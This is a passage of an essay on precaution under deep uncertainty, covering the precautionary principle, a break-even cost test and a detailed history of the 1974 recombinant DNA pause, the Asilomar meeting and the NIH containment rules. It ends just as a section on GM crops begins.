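# Precaution under deep uncertainty in recombinant DNA, GM crops, nanotechnology and Y2K, compared with frontier AI

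## Precaution, deep uncertainty and how to judge a decision afterwards

Governments and scientists have several times restricted or repaired a technology before anyone knew how dangerous it was. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, because they feared creating a new disease. From the late 1990s European governments held back genetically modified (GM) crops while American farmers planted them widely. In the 2000s British and American regulators asked manufacturers to report voluntarily which nanomaterials (particles and fibres a few billionths of a metre across) they were making, because they worried that some might injure the lungs as asbestos does. Before 1 January 2000 companies and governments spent heavily on repairing the Y2K bug, a fault in programs that stored only the last two digits of the year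 and could mistake 2000 for 1900. None of the feared disasters happened, though some smaller harms and faults did occur.

People have drawn opposite lessons from such episodes. One is that experts raise false alarms. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the fear that AI will wipe out humanity at the end of a line of failed forecasts going back to the aftermath of the First World War, when a British prime minister expected the next war to finish European civilisation. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other catastrophes that never came, and dismisses the warnings about AI along with them. The other lesson is that people prevented disaster by acting. An essay from the Social Science Research Council, an American research body,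 describes Y2K as a challenge "successfully met". Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without that action, and how much the decision-makers could have known.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious possible harm. It began in environmental law. A Swedish act of 1969 allowed authorities to restrict an activity if it posed a risk that was not too remote, without showing that damage would follow. West German clean-air law of about the same time contained a similar principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The OECD's *The precautionary principle*, which recounts this history, cites a count of at least 19 current definitions.

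The most familiar wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where damage threatens to be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against it. Texts of this kind are weak versions of the principle, because governments can't use unfinished science as a reason for doing nothing but can still argue that the damage would be slight or that the remedy costs too much for what it achieves.

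Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever introduces the technology. The standard example is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, campaigners and others drew it up in 1998. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", without requiring that the harm be serious or mentioning cost, and they wanted the activity's proponent to bear the burden of proof. The difference from the Rio wording matters most when evidence is thin. A suspect chemical that nobody has tested properly can stay on sale under the Rio wording until a government chooses to act, whereas the Wingspread wording requires its maker to make the case for it first.

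The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the fullest official attempt to turn precaution into a procedure. Officials may invoke the principle only if they have identified a possible harmful effect, scientists have evaluated it, and the risk remains too uncertain to determine. Their measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures, and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials should also decide who must produce the missing evidence. The Commission rejected zero risk as an aim, but accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response and that doing nothing is sometimes the right one. European law already treated drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until their makers proved otherwise. The Commission declined to make this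 burden of proof a general rule and left it to be argued case by case.

The Commission also asked, in effect, for a revision clause, a duty to review a rule and loosen or tighten it as evidence arrives. Critics cited by the OECD find this too optimistic. They object that the Commission never specified how much evidence should trigger action, and that it assumed officials can easily reverse a precautionary decision. In practice, they argue, a restriction may stigmatize a technology even after the evidence against it no longer holds up.

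*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* sets out the broader objection that weak versions of the principle are trivial, since nobody demands certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions are incoherent, since precautionary rules can themselves do harm and so violate the principle. The charge of triviality underrates how much proof officials have demanded in practice. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, it took more than 40 years of research and public argument, between the 1940s and the 1980s, before governments applied what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer. The charge of incoherence is stronger. A ban on a new vaccine also "raises threats of harm", so a rule that considers only threats forbids both the vaccine and the ban. The Commission's version largely avoids this problem because it compares action with inaction,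 but the decision then depends mostly on that comparison, and somebody has to judge how likely the harm is.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Suppose a neighbour brings mushrooms to dinner. If they come from a shop, and inspectors' records show that one box in a million makes somebody ill, the guests face a *risk*, because they know what can go wrong and how often it does. If the neighbour picked them in a wood, the guests face *uncertainty*, because they know what a poisonous mushroom does but not how likely it is that the neighbour made a mistake. If the species is new to science, and two specialists disagree about whether anything in it can damage the liver, the guests can't get a probability from them, because the specialists have no shared explanation of how the harm would happen.

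The last situation is *deep uncertainty*, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or even on how the technology leads to them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American policy research institute that developed many of the methods for such cases, also includes disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. For example, people who agree on every fact about GM crops may still disagree about how much a wild meadow is worth.

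Our knowledge of a technology can move from one state to another. The European Environment Agency classes asbestos as a matter of risk from about 1930, because doctors by then knew that the dust damaged the lungs. Yet until 1959 they were ignorant of mesothelioma, the cancer of the lung's lining that asbestos also causes, so nobody had considered it even as an unlikely harm.

### False alarms and missed warnings

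A regulator who has to decide before the evidence is complete can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is action taken against a risk that later evidence shows was not there. A *missed warning*, or false negative, is a real harm that went unregulated despite early signs. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case histories, mostly covers missed warnings, including leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

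Letting fewer harmful products through tends to mean restricting more harmless ones, and vice versa, because the early evidence about both looks much alike. In an invented example, ten of 100 new products are harmful. A regulator who restricts every product with a worrying test result might stop nine of the harmful products, but also thirty harmless ones. A regulator who waits for strong evidence might stop only three harmless products, but let six harmful ones through. Only better tests reduce both errors, which is a reason to fund research while a restriction is in force.

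How much evidence a decision requires is partly a matter of law. The European Environment Agency places legal standards of proof on a rough scale of probability. It puts "reasonable grounds for concern", the European Commission's phrase, at 33 to 65 per cent. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law let the authorities act against a substance on a "scientific suspicion of risk", which the scale puts at 10 to 33 per cent, but required a manufacturer defending a suspect substance to show its safety beyond reasonable doubt, at 90 per cent or more. Shifting the burden of proof in effect means choosing more false alarms and fewer missed warnings.

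The two errors also differ in who notices them. People harmed after a missed warning may eventually be diagnosed and hire a lawyer. A false alarm imposes compliance costs, which companies see at once and complain about. It also imposes a *cost of delay*, the benefits lost while a useful technology is held back, and the people who would have benefited often never learn of it.

### Justified in advance and justified in hindsight

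A decision is *justified in advance* if it was sensible given what people could know when they made it. It is *justified in hindsight* if later evidence shows that it prevented more harm than it caused. A mayor who evacuates a coastal town because forecasters see a one-in-three chance of a hurricane has probably decided well, even if the storm misses and residents lose wages. A mayor who ignores the same forecast and sees the storm miss has been lucky. A warning can therefore turn out to be a false alarm even if the person who raised it was right to do so.

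Hindsight can also fail to settle whether a decision was right. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes a thought experiment in which a regulator with modern scientific knowledge has to approve the first steam engine. Knowing about global warming, the regulator might well refuse, and so also forgo the escape from general scarcity that industry made possible. After two centuries of evidence, people still disagree about which decision would have been right, and nobody in the early 1800s could have foreseen either consequence in any detail.

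The *prevention paradox* is that successful prevention leaves no visible harm, so the warning looks like a false alarm. (Epidemiologists use the phrase differently, for a measure that helps a population greatly but each person in it very little.) Y2K is the usual example. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* accepts that little went wrong but says that people who concluded they had been misled "couldn't have been more mistaken". In *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin looks back on the same outcome and judges that the best policy in most cases was *fix on failure*, which means waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it.

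A quiet outcome does not by itself show whether the repairs worked or there was little to repair. For some technologies, it may only mean that the harm is slow to appear, as with asbestos cancers, which appear decades after exposure. People can invoke the prevention paradox to defend any expensive precaution, even a useless one, so the argument counts for little without a comparison to a place that faced the same danger and did less about it. Y2K allows such a comparison because, as Quiggin points out, some schools, businesses and entire countries had done little or nothing to prepare.

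### A break-even test

Judging a decision in advance requires some standard of what was sensible, and the simplest one compares expected costs. Let *L* be the loss if the feared harm occurs, *p* the probability that it occurs if nobody acts, *r* the fraction of the loss that a measure would remove, and *C* the cost of the measure, including the cost of delay. Without the measure the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, society pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The measure is worth taking when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

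*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The break-even probability is *p\** = *C* / (*r* × *L*). The measure is worth its cost only if the probability is higher than this.

Suppose a government is considering a rule on a new industrial solvent. The rule would cost $20 million and prevent 80 per cent of a possible $500 million in medical costs and lost work. The break-even probability of harm is 20 / (0.8 × 500), or 5 per cent. If the true probability is 10 per cent, the rule prevents an expected $40 million in losses, which is more than it costs, so it is worth having.

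The restriction will also turn out to have been unnecessary nine times in ten. A government that restricted ten such solvents would spend $200 million and, on average, prevent $400 million in losses from the one that was dangerous. Critics could list nine false alarms, even though each restriction was justified when it was made. The number of past false alarms is therefore little help in judging whether the precautions were foolish unless one also knows what each cost and how large the avoided loss would have been.

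A 1965 paper by the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, which the European Environment Agency quotes with approval, uses the same reasoning without the algebra. Bradford Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, since little harm would follow if the suspicion proved wrong, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked. The break-even probability rises with the burden a measure imposes.

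The test does not require an exact *p*, only knowing whether it is above or below 5 per cent. Under deep uncertainty, even that may be impossible to know. One toxicologist might put the chance of harm from the solvent at 1 per cent, believing that the body breaks it down, while another puts it at 20 per cent, believing that it builds up in the liver. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 10.5 per cent, which supports the rule, but giving the higher estimate less than about a fifth of the weight reverses the result. The decision therefore depends on how much weight an official gives each toxicologist, and nothing in the evidence shows that the weights should be equal.

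The other terms are just as uncertain. If the solvent does its damage through the skin and the rule only requires better ventilation, *r* is close to zero and no plausible value of *L* will justify the measure. If *r* and *L* are both half what the government assumed, the break-even probability rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The formula also treats the decision as final, so it leaves out the value of having time to learn, and it counts an irreversible loss the same as a reversible one of equal size.

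RAND recommends that decision makers in this position look for a policy that does tolerably well across many possible futures and that they can adjust as evidence arrives, rather than the one that looks best under their best estimate. For the solvent, that might be a provisional exposure limit, with a study of whether the chemical builds up in the liver. If the limit cost $4 million and removed half the loss, its break-even probability would be 1.6 per cent, not far above the less worried toxicologist's estimate.

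## The recombinant DNA pause and its containment rules

The toxicologists in the solvent example could name an organ at risk and estimate the odds of harm. The biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s had very few measurements and no recorded case of harm. They paused part of their own research in 1974 and resumed most of it seven months later. From 1976 they worked under rules that the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), loosened as evidence arrived.

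### Foreign genes in a gut bacterium

DNA is the long molecule that carries an organism's hereditary information, and a gene is a stretch of it that usually codes for one protein. Many bacteria contain plasmids, small rings of DNA that sit apart from the chromosome and copy themselves. To splice in a foreign gene, a biologist takes plasmids out of a bacterium, cuts them open with an enzyme, and mixes them with similarly cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the rings close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist puts these rings back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece every time they divide. The identical descendants of one such cell form a clone. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the inserted piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell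 that already has thousands.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which biologists knew well and could grow easily, but which also lives in the human intestine. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in mice and hamsters and makes human cells grow abnormally in culture, although the National Academies' *Safety Regulations* notes that nobody had shown that it causes cancer in people. Robert Pollack, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, led the objections, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. The worry was that bacteria swallowed by accident might settle and multiply in the gut, carrying the tumour virus's genes with them.

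Berg's group intended to use K-12, a laboratory strain that most biologists thought could no longer live outside a culture dish. Microbiologists feared that it might still come into contact with the ordinary *E. coli* in the intestine. Berg called off the experiment early in 1972. According to the microbiologist Norman Zinder, quoted in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), the gene splicers had been slow to see the problem because most had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and had never learned how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves.

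A second fear was that the experiments might spread antibiotic resistance. Some of the first spliced plasmids carried resistance genes, and *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A resistance gene spliced into *E. coli* might therefore end up in an infection that doctors could no longer treat.

### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

In 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, described methods that made splicing much easier. Biologists who heard him at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy made Berg chairman of a committee. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids to try the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, and he recalls in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

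The committee answered in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. Type 2 would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself. Many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, so the signatories wanted people to think hard before splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but they did not ask for a halt to that work.

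They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and accepted that some worthwhile experiments would be late or might never happen. The pause was to last until the hazards were better assessed or there were adequate ways of keeping the molecules from spreading. To help meet these conditions, they asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause.

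The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with suitable containment, meaning barriers that keep an experiment from affecting the outside world. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted stricter containment at the beginning. Some experiments remained off limits, including splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

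The agreement was not unanimous. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), he voted against the organisers' document, as did Stanley Cohen, another signatory, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

### How the NIH rules worked

The NIH's new committee first met immediately after Asilomar. By December it had three competing drafts, which its members compared line by line, voting on each item. After a public hearing, the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, released the final rules on 23 June 1976. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. For example, the Asilomar wording required only minimal containment for putting a segment of SV40 unconnected with cancer into *E. coli*, but the NIH rules required P3 or P4, the two highest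 levels of physical containment. The NIH could also stop the grant of anyone who broke its rules.

These were tiered rules, meaning that their strictness rose with the estimated danger of the experiment. They combined two scales. One, from P1 to P4, covered the laboratory:

- **P1** was an ordinary microbiology laboratory, with work on open benches and no special engineering. Even the public could walk in.
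- **P2** required a steriliser somewhere in the building and limited access during experiments. Anything likely to throw much fine spray into the air had to happen inside a ventilated safety cabinet.
- **P3** required a separate area behind airlocks or double doors, with air flowing inwards. Scientists could open a vessel only inside a cabinet.
- **P4** was the type of laboratory built for the most dangerous known germs. Scientists worked through gloves fixed into gas-tight cabinets and showered on the way out, and the building sterilised its own waste and filtered its exhaust air.

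The other scale, from EK1 to EK3, covered the bacterium. EK1 meant the standard K-12 strain with plasmids that do not easily move between cells. EK2 meant a strain so weakened by genetic changes that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A biologist might, for instance, make the bacteria sensitive to sunlight and bile in the gut, and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. An EK2 system became EK3 once further tests, such as tests in animals, confirmed its weakness. No EK3 system existed in 1976, and the NIH committee had approved the first EK2 system only that April.

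The required combination depended mainly on where the DNA came from. The most common design was the "shotgun" experiment, in which a biologist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the pieces at random, without knowing what they do.

| Source of the DNA spliced into *E. coli* K-12 | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Animal viruses, including permitted tumour viruses | P4 + EK2 or P3 + EK3 |
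| Adult tissue from primates | P4 + EK2 or P3 + EK3 |
| Embryos or germ cells from primates | P3 + EK2 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 + EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 + EK2 |
| Most plants | P2 + EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 + EK1 |

Fredrickson gave two reasons for ranking species by their closeness to humans. A bacterium that made a human-like hormone or enzyme could disturb the body more than one that made a frog's version. Tissue from a close relative was also more likely to contain viruses that can infect people. Embryos ranked lower than adults because they had had less time to pick up such viruses.

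Six kinds of experiment remained forbidden. Asilomar had already ruled out three of them. The other three were making a plant disease more virulent, spreading drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally if this could compromise treatment, and releasing modified organisms into the environment. Environmental release later became the central dispute over GM crops.

### Working out the level for human insulin

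Suppose that in 1976 a biologist wanted to find the human insulin gene by a shotgun experiment on tissue from an adult pancreas. The rules for primate DNA required either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. Nobody had an EK3 strain, so the biologist would have needed a P4 maximum-security laboratory, and the NIH thought that fewer than 30 sites in the United States could qualify.

If the biologist first used chemical or physical methods to purify the wanted piece of DNA to about 99 per cent, and it contained no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step, to P3 with EK2. Once the biologist had cloned the DNA, studied the clone thoroughly and persuaded the NIH that it was free of harmful genes, work with it could move to P2 and EK1, which most university departments could manage. The same gene thus needed less containment as people learned more about the DNA they were handling.

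Fredrickson used insulin to explain why caution made sense. A bacterium that produced it might be a great benefit in a fermenter but "a nuisance or possibly dangerous" if it could survive elsewhere. The rules therefore treated making such a bacterium as one of the more suspect uses of the technique, even though it was also one of the most useful anyone hoped for.

### What anyone could calculate in 1976

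NIH staff tried to put a number on the danger. For harm to occur, a modified bacterium had to escape, survive, settle somewhere it could multiply, reach a victim in sufficient numbers, and make enough of a harmful protein. For a hypothetical low-risk experiment, they put the chance of escape at 1 in 100, of survival at 1 in 10,000, and of settling at 1 in a million. They had no figures at all for the later steps, so they assumed that each of these was certain to happen. The result was

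1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000,

or one in a trillion. As the staff pointed out, one then has to compare this with the number of bacteria grown. At a billion per millilitre, a single litre holds a trillion of them, so the expected number of harmful events is about one. But if each of the four later steps had a probability of one in ten, it would be one in 10,000. The calculation supports either alarm or calm, depending on the steps about which nobody knew anything. This is deep uncertainty in the sense defined earlier, with the difference that biologists could hope to measure some of the missing terms.

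There were also reasons for calm. A bacterium carrying useless foreign DNA should grow more slowly than its wild relatives. The NIH calculated that a strain making up 90 per cent of a population but growing 10 per cent more slowly than the rest would fall to one cell in a million in about 200 generations, or roughly eight days. In feeding tests, K-12 did not usually colonise a normal bowel, even when people and calves swallowed very large doses. Doctors had also accidentally injected millions of people with SV40, which contaminated early batches of polio vaccine. The NIH found little evidence that the virus had made anyone ill, though a search for cancers was still under way.

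But bacteria reproduce. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an NIH paper that records reactions to the draft, includes the biologist Robert Sinsheimer's warning that a living organism, unlike the pesticide DDT, keeps multiplying after people stop making it. Sinsheimer wanted the work moved to microbes that have nothing to do with humans or other animals. Berg replied that biologists knew *E. coli* far better than any alternative, and so had the best chance of building a safe strain from it. An unfamiliar organism would have raised unanswered questions of its own.

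The philosopher Daniel Callahan argued that scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do this research, so the benefit of the doubt belonged to the "worriers". This is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle that campaigners drew up at Wingspread two decades later. But Callahan did not conclude that the work should stop, and called the draft rules reasonable and prudent. People who disagreed about who bore the burden of proof could still agree on graded containment.

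### Tests on people, calves and mice

The evidence on K-12 began with feeding tests, in which people swallowed billions of the bacteria. Some live K-12 turned up in their stools, so cells could survive the gut even though they rarely settled there. The surviving cells had time to pass plasmids to the resident bacteria. Researchers estimated that such transfers occurred at a frequency of no more than one in ten billion per day in calves fed antibiotics, which favour newcomers by disturbing the gut's normal population. In a laboratory accident, a person would swallow perhaps a few hundred or thousand bacteria. The draft rules nevertheless barred anyone taking antibiotics from working with spliced K-12 until a week after treatment ended.

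The committee proposed a harsher test for the weakened EK2 strains. A biologist would put an easily detected gene, such as one for ampicillin resistance, on a plasmid in the weakened strain, then mix that strain with two others, one good at moving plasmids between cells and one healthy enough to keep any plasmid it received. The biologist would keep all three in a broth without the nutrients the weakened strain needed and count how often the marker gene survived in any of them. The committee chose these conditions to give the foreign DNA its best chance of escape. The strain would pass if no more than one cell in 100 million perpetuated that DNA.

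None of this tested whether a bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes could infect an animal. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had urged the NIH to settle the argument by carrying out the most worrying experiments itself, inside P4 laboratories. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH did this with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, and published the results in *Science* in 1979. Polyoma was a good choice because it does not infect people, while mice catch it easily and produce antibodies that reveal even a slight infection.

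The team spliced the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, grew the plasmids in weakened *E. coli*, and fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Purified plasmids did not either, unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA free from the rest of the plasmid. Some constructs with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end could infect mice when injected, but they were many orders of magnitude less infectious than the virus itself. The many laboratories that grew polyoma in the ordinary way were therefore handling something far more dangerous than the spliced version.

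Splicing had not made the viral genes harmless, however. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, researchers grew polyoma DNA in the same kind of weakened *E. coli*, extracted it, and applied it to rat cells in culture. It efficiently gave the cells the altered growth typical of tumours, and one of the two fragments they tried was enough. The mice were protected because the bacteria delivered the DNA to mouse cells very poorly. The result covers one virus and one family of hosts, so extending it to other viruses meant assuming that bacteria would deliver those viruses' DNA equally poorly. But it measured a step that the 1976 calculation had treated as certain.

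### How the rules loosened

The first large relaxation of the rules came before these results appeared. In June 1977, specialists on intestinal bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. According to Talbot, they agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. Making a gut bacterium dangerous takes many genes working together, and K-12 has lost several of the genes it would need just to live in the intestine. Further meetings dealt with viruses and plant diseases. The NIH published a new draft, received 170 comments, held another hearing, and in December 1978 issued revised rules that lowered the containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones.

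This step rested largely on experts on infection reviewing what they already knew. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) and earlier work, the historian of science Susan Wright argued that the consensus at Falmouth was mainly that K-12 could not start an epidemic. In her account, participants were less sure whether the inserted genes might pass to hardier bacteria or harm an individual laboratory worker, but these reservations were missing from the version that reached the public. If she is right, the 1978 revision went somewhat further than its evidence, and the mouse experiments supplied part of the missing support a few months later.

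Talbot thought the most important change in 1978 was perhaps procedural. The Asilomar organisers had wanted regular review, and the 1976 rules promised it at least once a year. The 1978 version had a full revision clause that let anyone propose a change and required the NIH to publish it at least 30 days before the committee met and the committee to discuss it in public. The rules then changed about every three months, almost always towards less containment, more exemptions and fewer advance approvals. The NIH adopted a programme of risk experiments in 1979 and updated it in 1981.

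By 1979 scientists were doing work that the 1974 letter had asked them to put off. For example, Hager, Chang and colleagues copied the DNA of a tumour virus in an approved EK2 strain (*Molecular cloning of the Harvey sarcoma virus closed circular DNA intermediates*, 1979). During the 1980s most experiments moved to the lowest levels of physical and biological containment.

The growing record of work without known harm was evidence that the research was safe. By 1983 scientists had made millions of clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. That record alone would be subject to the prevention paradox, since strict containment might have kept people safe. But the NIH lowered the barriers in stages while the number of experiments grew enormously. If spliced *E. coli* had been even moderately dangerous and only P3 rooms were containing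 it, laboratory workers should have started to fall ill as the work moved to open benches. A cancer that takes decades to develop would have escaped notice in 1983, so the polyoma experiments were better evidence about that possibility than the lack of sick technicians.

### What the caution cost

The pause disrupted little research because it covered only two types of experiment and lasted about seven months. The 1976 rules were more expensive. A safety cabinet for P3 work cost about $5,000, and the NIH expected to need one for every three researchers. Refitting an older laboratory with the right airflow cost around $200 per square foot, which the agency admitted might stop some institutions from doing moderate-risk work. A P4 suite with two 10-by-20-foot rooms cost about $750,000. P1 and P2 work needed little or no new equipment, so for most experiments on plants, and on bacteria that swap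 genes with *E. coli*, the rules mainly added paperwork.

Delay was probably the larger burden. Shotgun experiments on mammals had to wait for approved EK2 strains, and those on primates also had to wait for a P4 laboratory. Studies of tumour viruses, which many biologists regarded as the best way to find out how cancer starts, were among the worst affected. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert travelled to Porton Down, a military research site in England, to use a P4 laboratory for its experiments with the human insulin gene.

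Patients may not have waited much longer for insulin as a result. The Californian company Genentech and its academic partners built the gene chemically instead of taking it from human tissue, so they avoided most of the containment requirements. They announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. In the meantime, diabetics had insulin from pigs and cattle. The loss to basic research is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which discoveries would have come earlier, and the NIH gave prices for equipment but did not estimate the total loss from the delay.

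The tiers kept the burden on researchers light where suspicion was weakest. A P1 rule that mostly enforced good habits passed the break-even test even if the chance of harm was tiny. Requiring P4 for all work on adult primate DNA was justified only if harm was much more likely, and here the evidence was thinner. Ray Thornton, a former congressman who chaired the NIH committee from 1980 to 1982, later called the first restrictions "perhaps too severe". In an explanation quoted by the National Academies, he said the molecular biologists had not consulted immunologists, epidemiologists and others who understood how diseases spread. Lack of expertise had made the biologists slow to notice the danger in 1971, and it also led them to overestimate the danger a few years later.

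### Cambridge, Congress and private companies

The public had almost no part in this until 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council appointed a review board whose members included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules, with a few additions. The council agreed the following month. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland also made the rules compulsory.

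Local governments needed their own laws because the NIH could bind only the scientists it funded. Other federal agencies adopted its rules, but a private company could legally ignore them. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits raised the problem with President Ford in July 1976, and a committee of federal agencies recommended legislation the next year. During 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills and heard more than 100 witnesses. The members disagreed about so many provisions that none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

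In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme for companies to register experiments and have their strains certified. The National Academies report that industry complied. This is somewhat reassuring, but the lack of binding rules for companies mattered most in the late 1970s, when the NIH rules were strict and the first gene-splicing companies had the most to gain from avoiding them. If the hazard had been real, one careless company could have released it whatever the universities did.

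### Proportionate caution, or scientists keeping control

People still disagree about the episode. At a 2025 conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, the lead organiser, historian Luis Campos, described three competing ways of remembering the original meeting. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, some people see it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of good science, and others as an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape regulation.

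The argument that the pause was needlessly disruptive relies heavily on hindsight. In July 1974 nobody had fed mice a bacterium carrying tumour-virus DNA, the organism lived in the human gut, and an escape might have been impossible to reverse. Putting off two types of experiment for seven months to find out more was a minor disruption, and the evidence available at the time justified it. The objection is stronger against the highest containment levels of 1976, since the feeding tests and the history of SV40 in vaccines already suggested a low risk. Even so, those levels did not last long, because the NIH had promised to review them and did.

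Later evidence has not shown that the rules prevented any disease, so in the strict sense they were not justified in hindsight. But before 1975 many molecular biologists had been careless with known pathogens and tumour viruses, and Grace reports that Berg counted better physical precautions in laboratories among Asilomar's most important results. Those precautions would have been worth having even if no one had suspected gene splicing was dangerous.

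The third view is about who decided and what they left out. Grace confirms that the organisers explicitly excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings from the agenda. Wright argued that reducing the issue to laboratory accidents suited the scientists, because it turned a political question into a technical one that only they could answer. On this reading, the NIH relaxed the rules partly because biologists wanted to get on with their work and companies had begun to see profits in it.

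Some direct evidence of motive comes from an essay republished by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops. The essay quotes David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, telling an audience in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. According to the essay, he also admitted that scientists were torn between their own interests and the public's.

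This criticism is only partly convincing on laboratory safety. The NIH's first rules were much tougher than those the scientists had written for themselves, and the Cambridge board, which had no stake in the research, reached nearly the same conclusion. The polyoma results would have been just as reassuring if the experimenters' motives had been worse. But the NIH was the main funder of the research it was overseeing, and its advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. It was 1978 before the agency enlarged the committee to 25 and reserved at least six places for people who knew about law, public attitudes, the environment or public health.

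The criticism is stronger on the excluded subjects, since no experiment on mice could show whether it was right to alter human heredity. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, places the meeting's legacy more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in any particular rule. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy goes further, arguing that the meeting's reputation as a success may have made it harder for scientists to take in the concerns of the public elsewhere in the world (summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

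Some scientists have reached a similar view for practical reasons. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science moves forward. In 1975, he said, so few people could splice genes that they could more or less control the work. The tools are now cheap and widespread, which makes another Asilomar hard to imagine.

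## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

In 1976 the NIH barred the scientists it funded from releasing modified organisms into the environment. In 1996 farmers sowed the first large commercial GM crops, on 1.7 million hectares, and by 2012 the area had grown a hundredfold (Phillips and Williams 2023, *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*). Very little of it was in Europe. In 2006 American farmers planted 54.6 million hectares, while Spain, the European Union's largest grower, planted 60,000 (Oliva and Zarrilli 2007, *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*). GM crops therefore allow a comparison that recombinant DNA did not, between a population that went ahead and one that mostly held back.

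### What people feared

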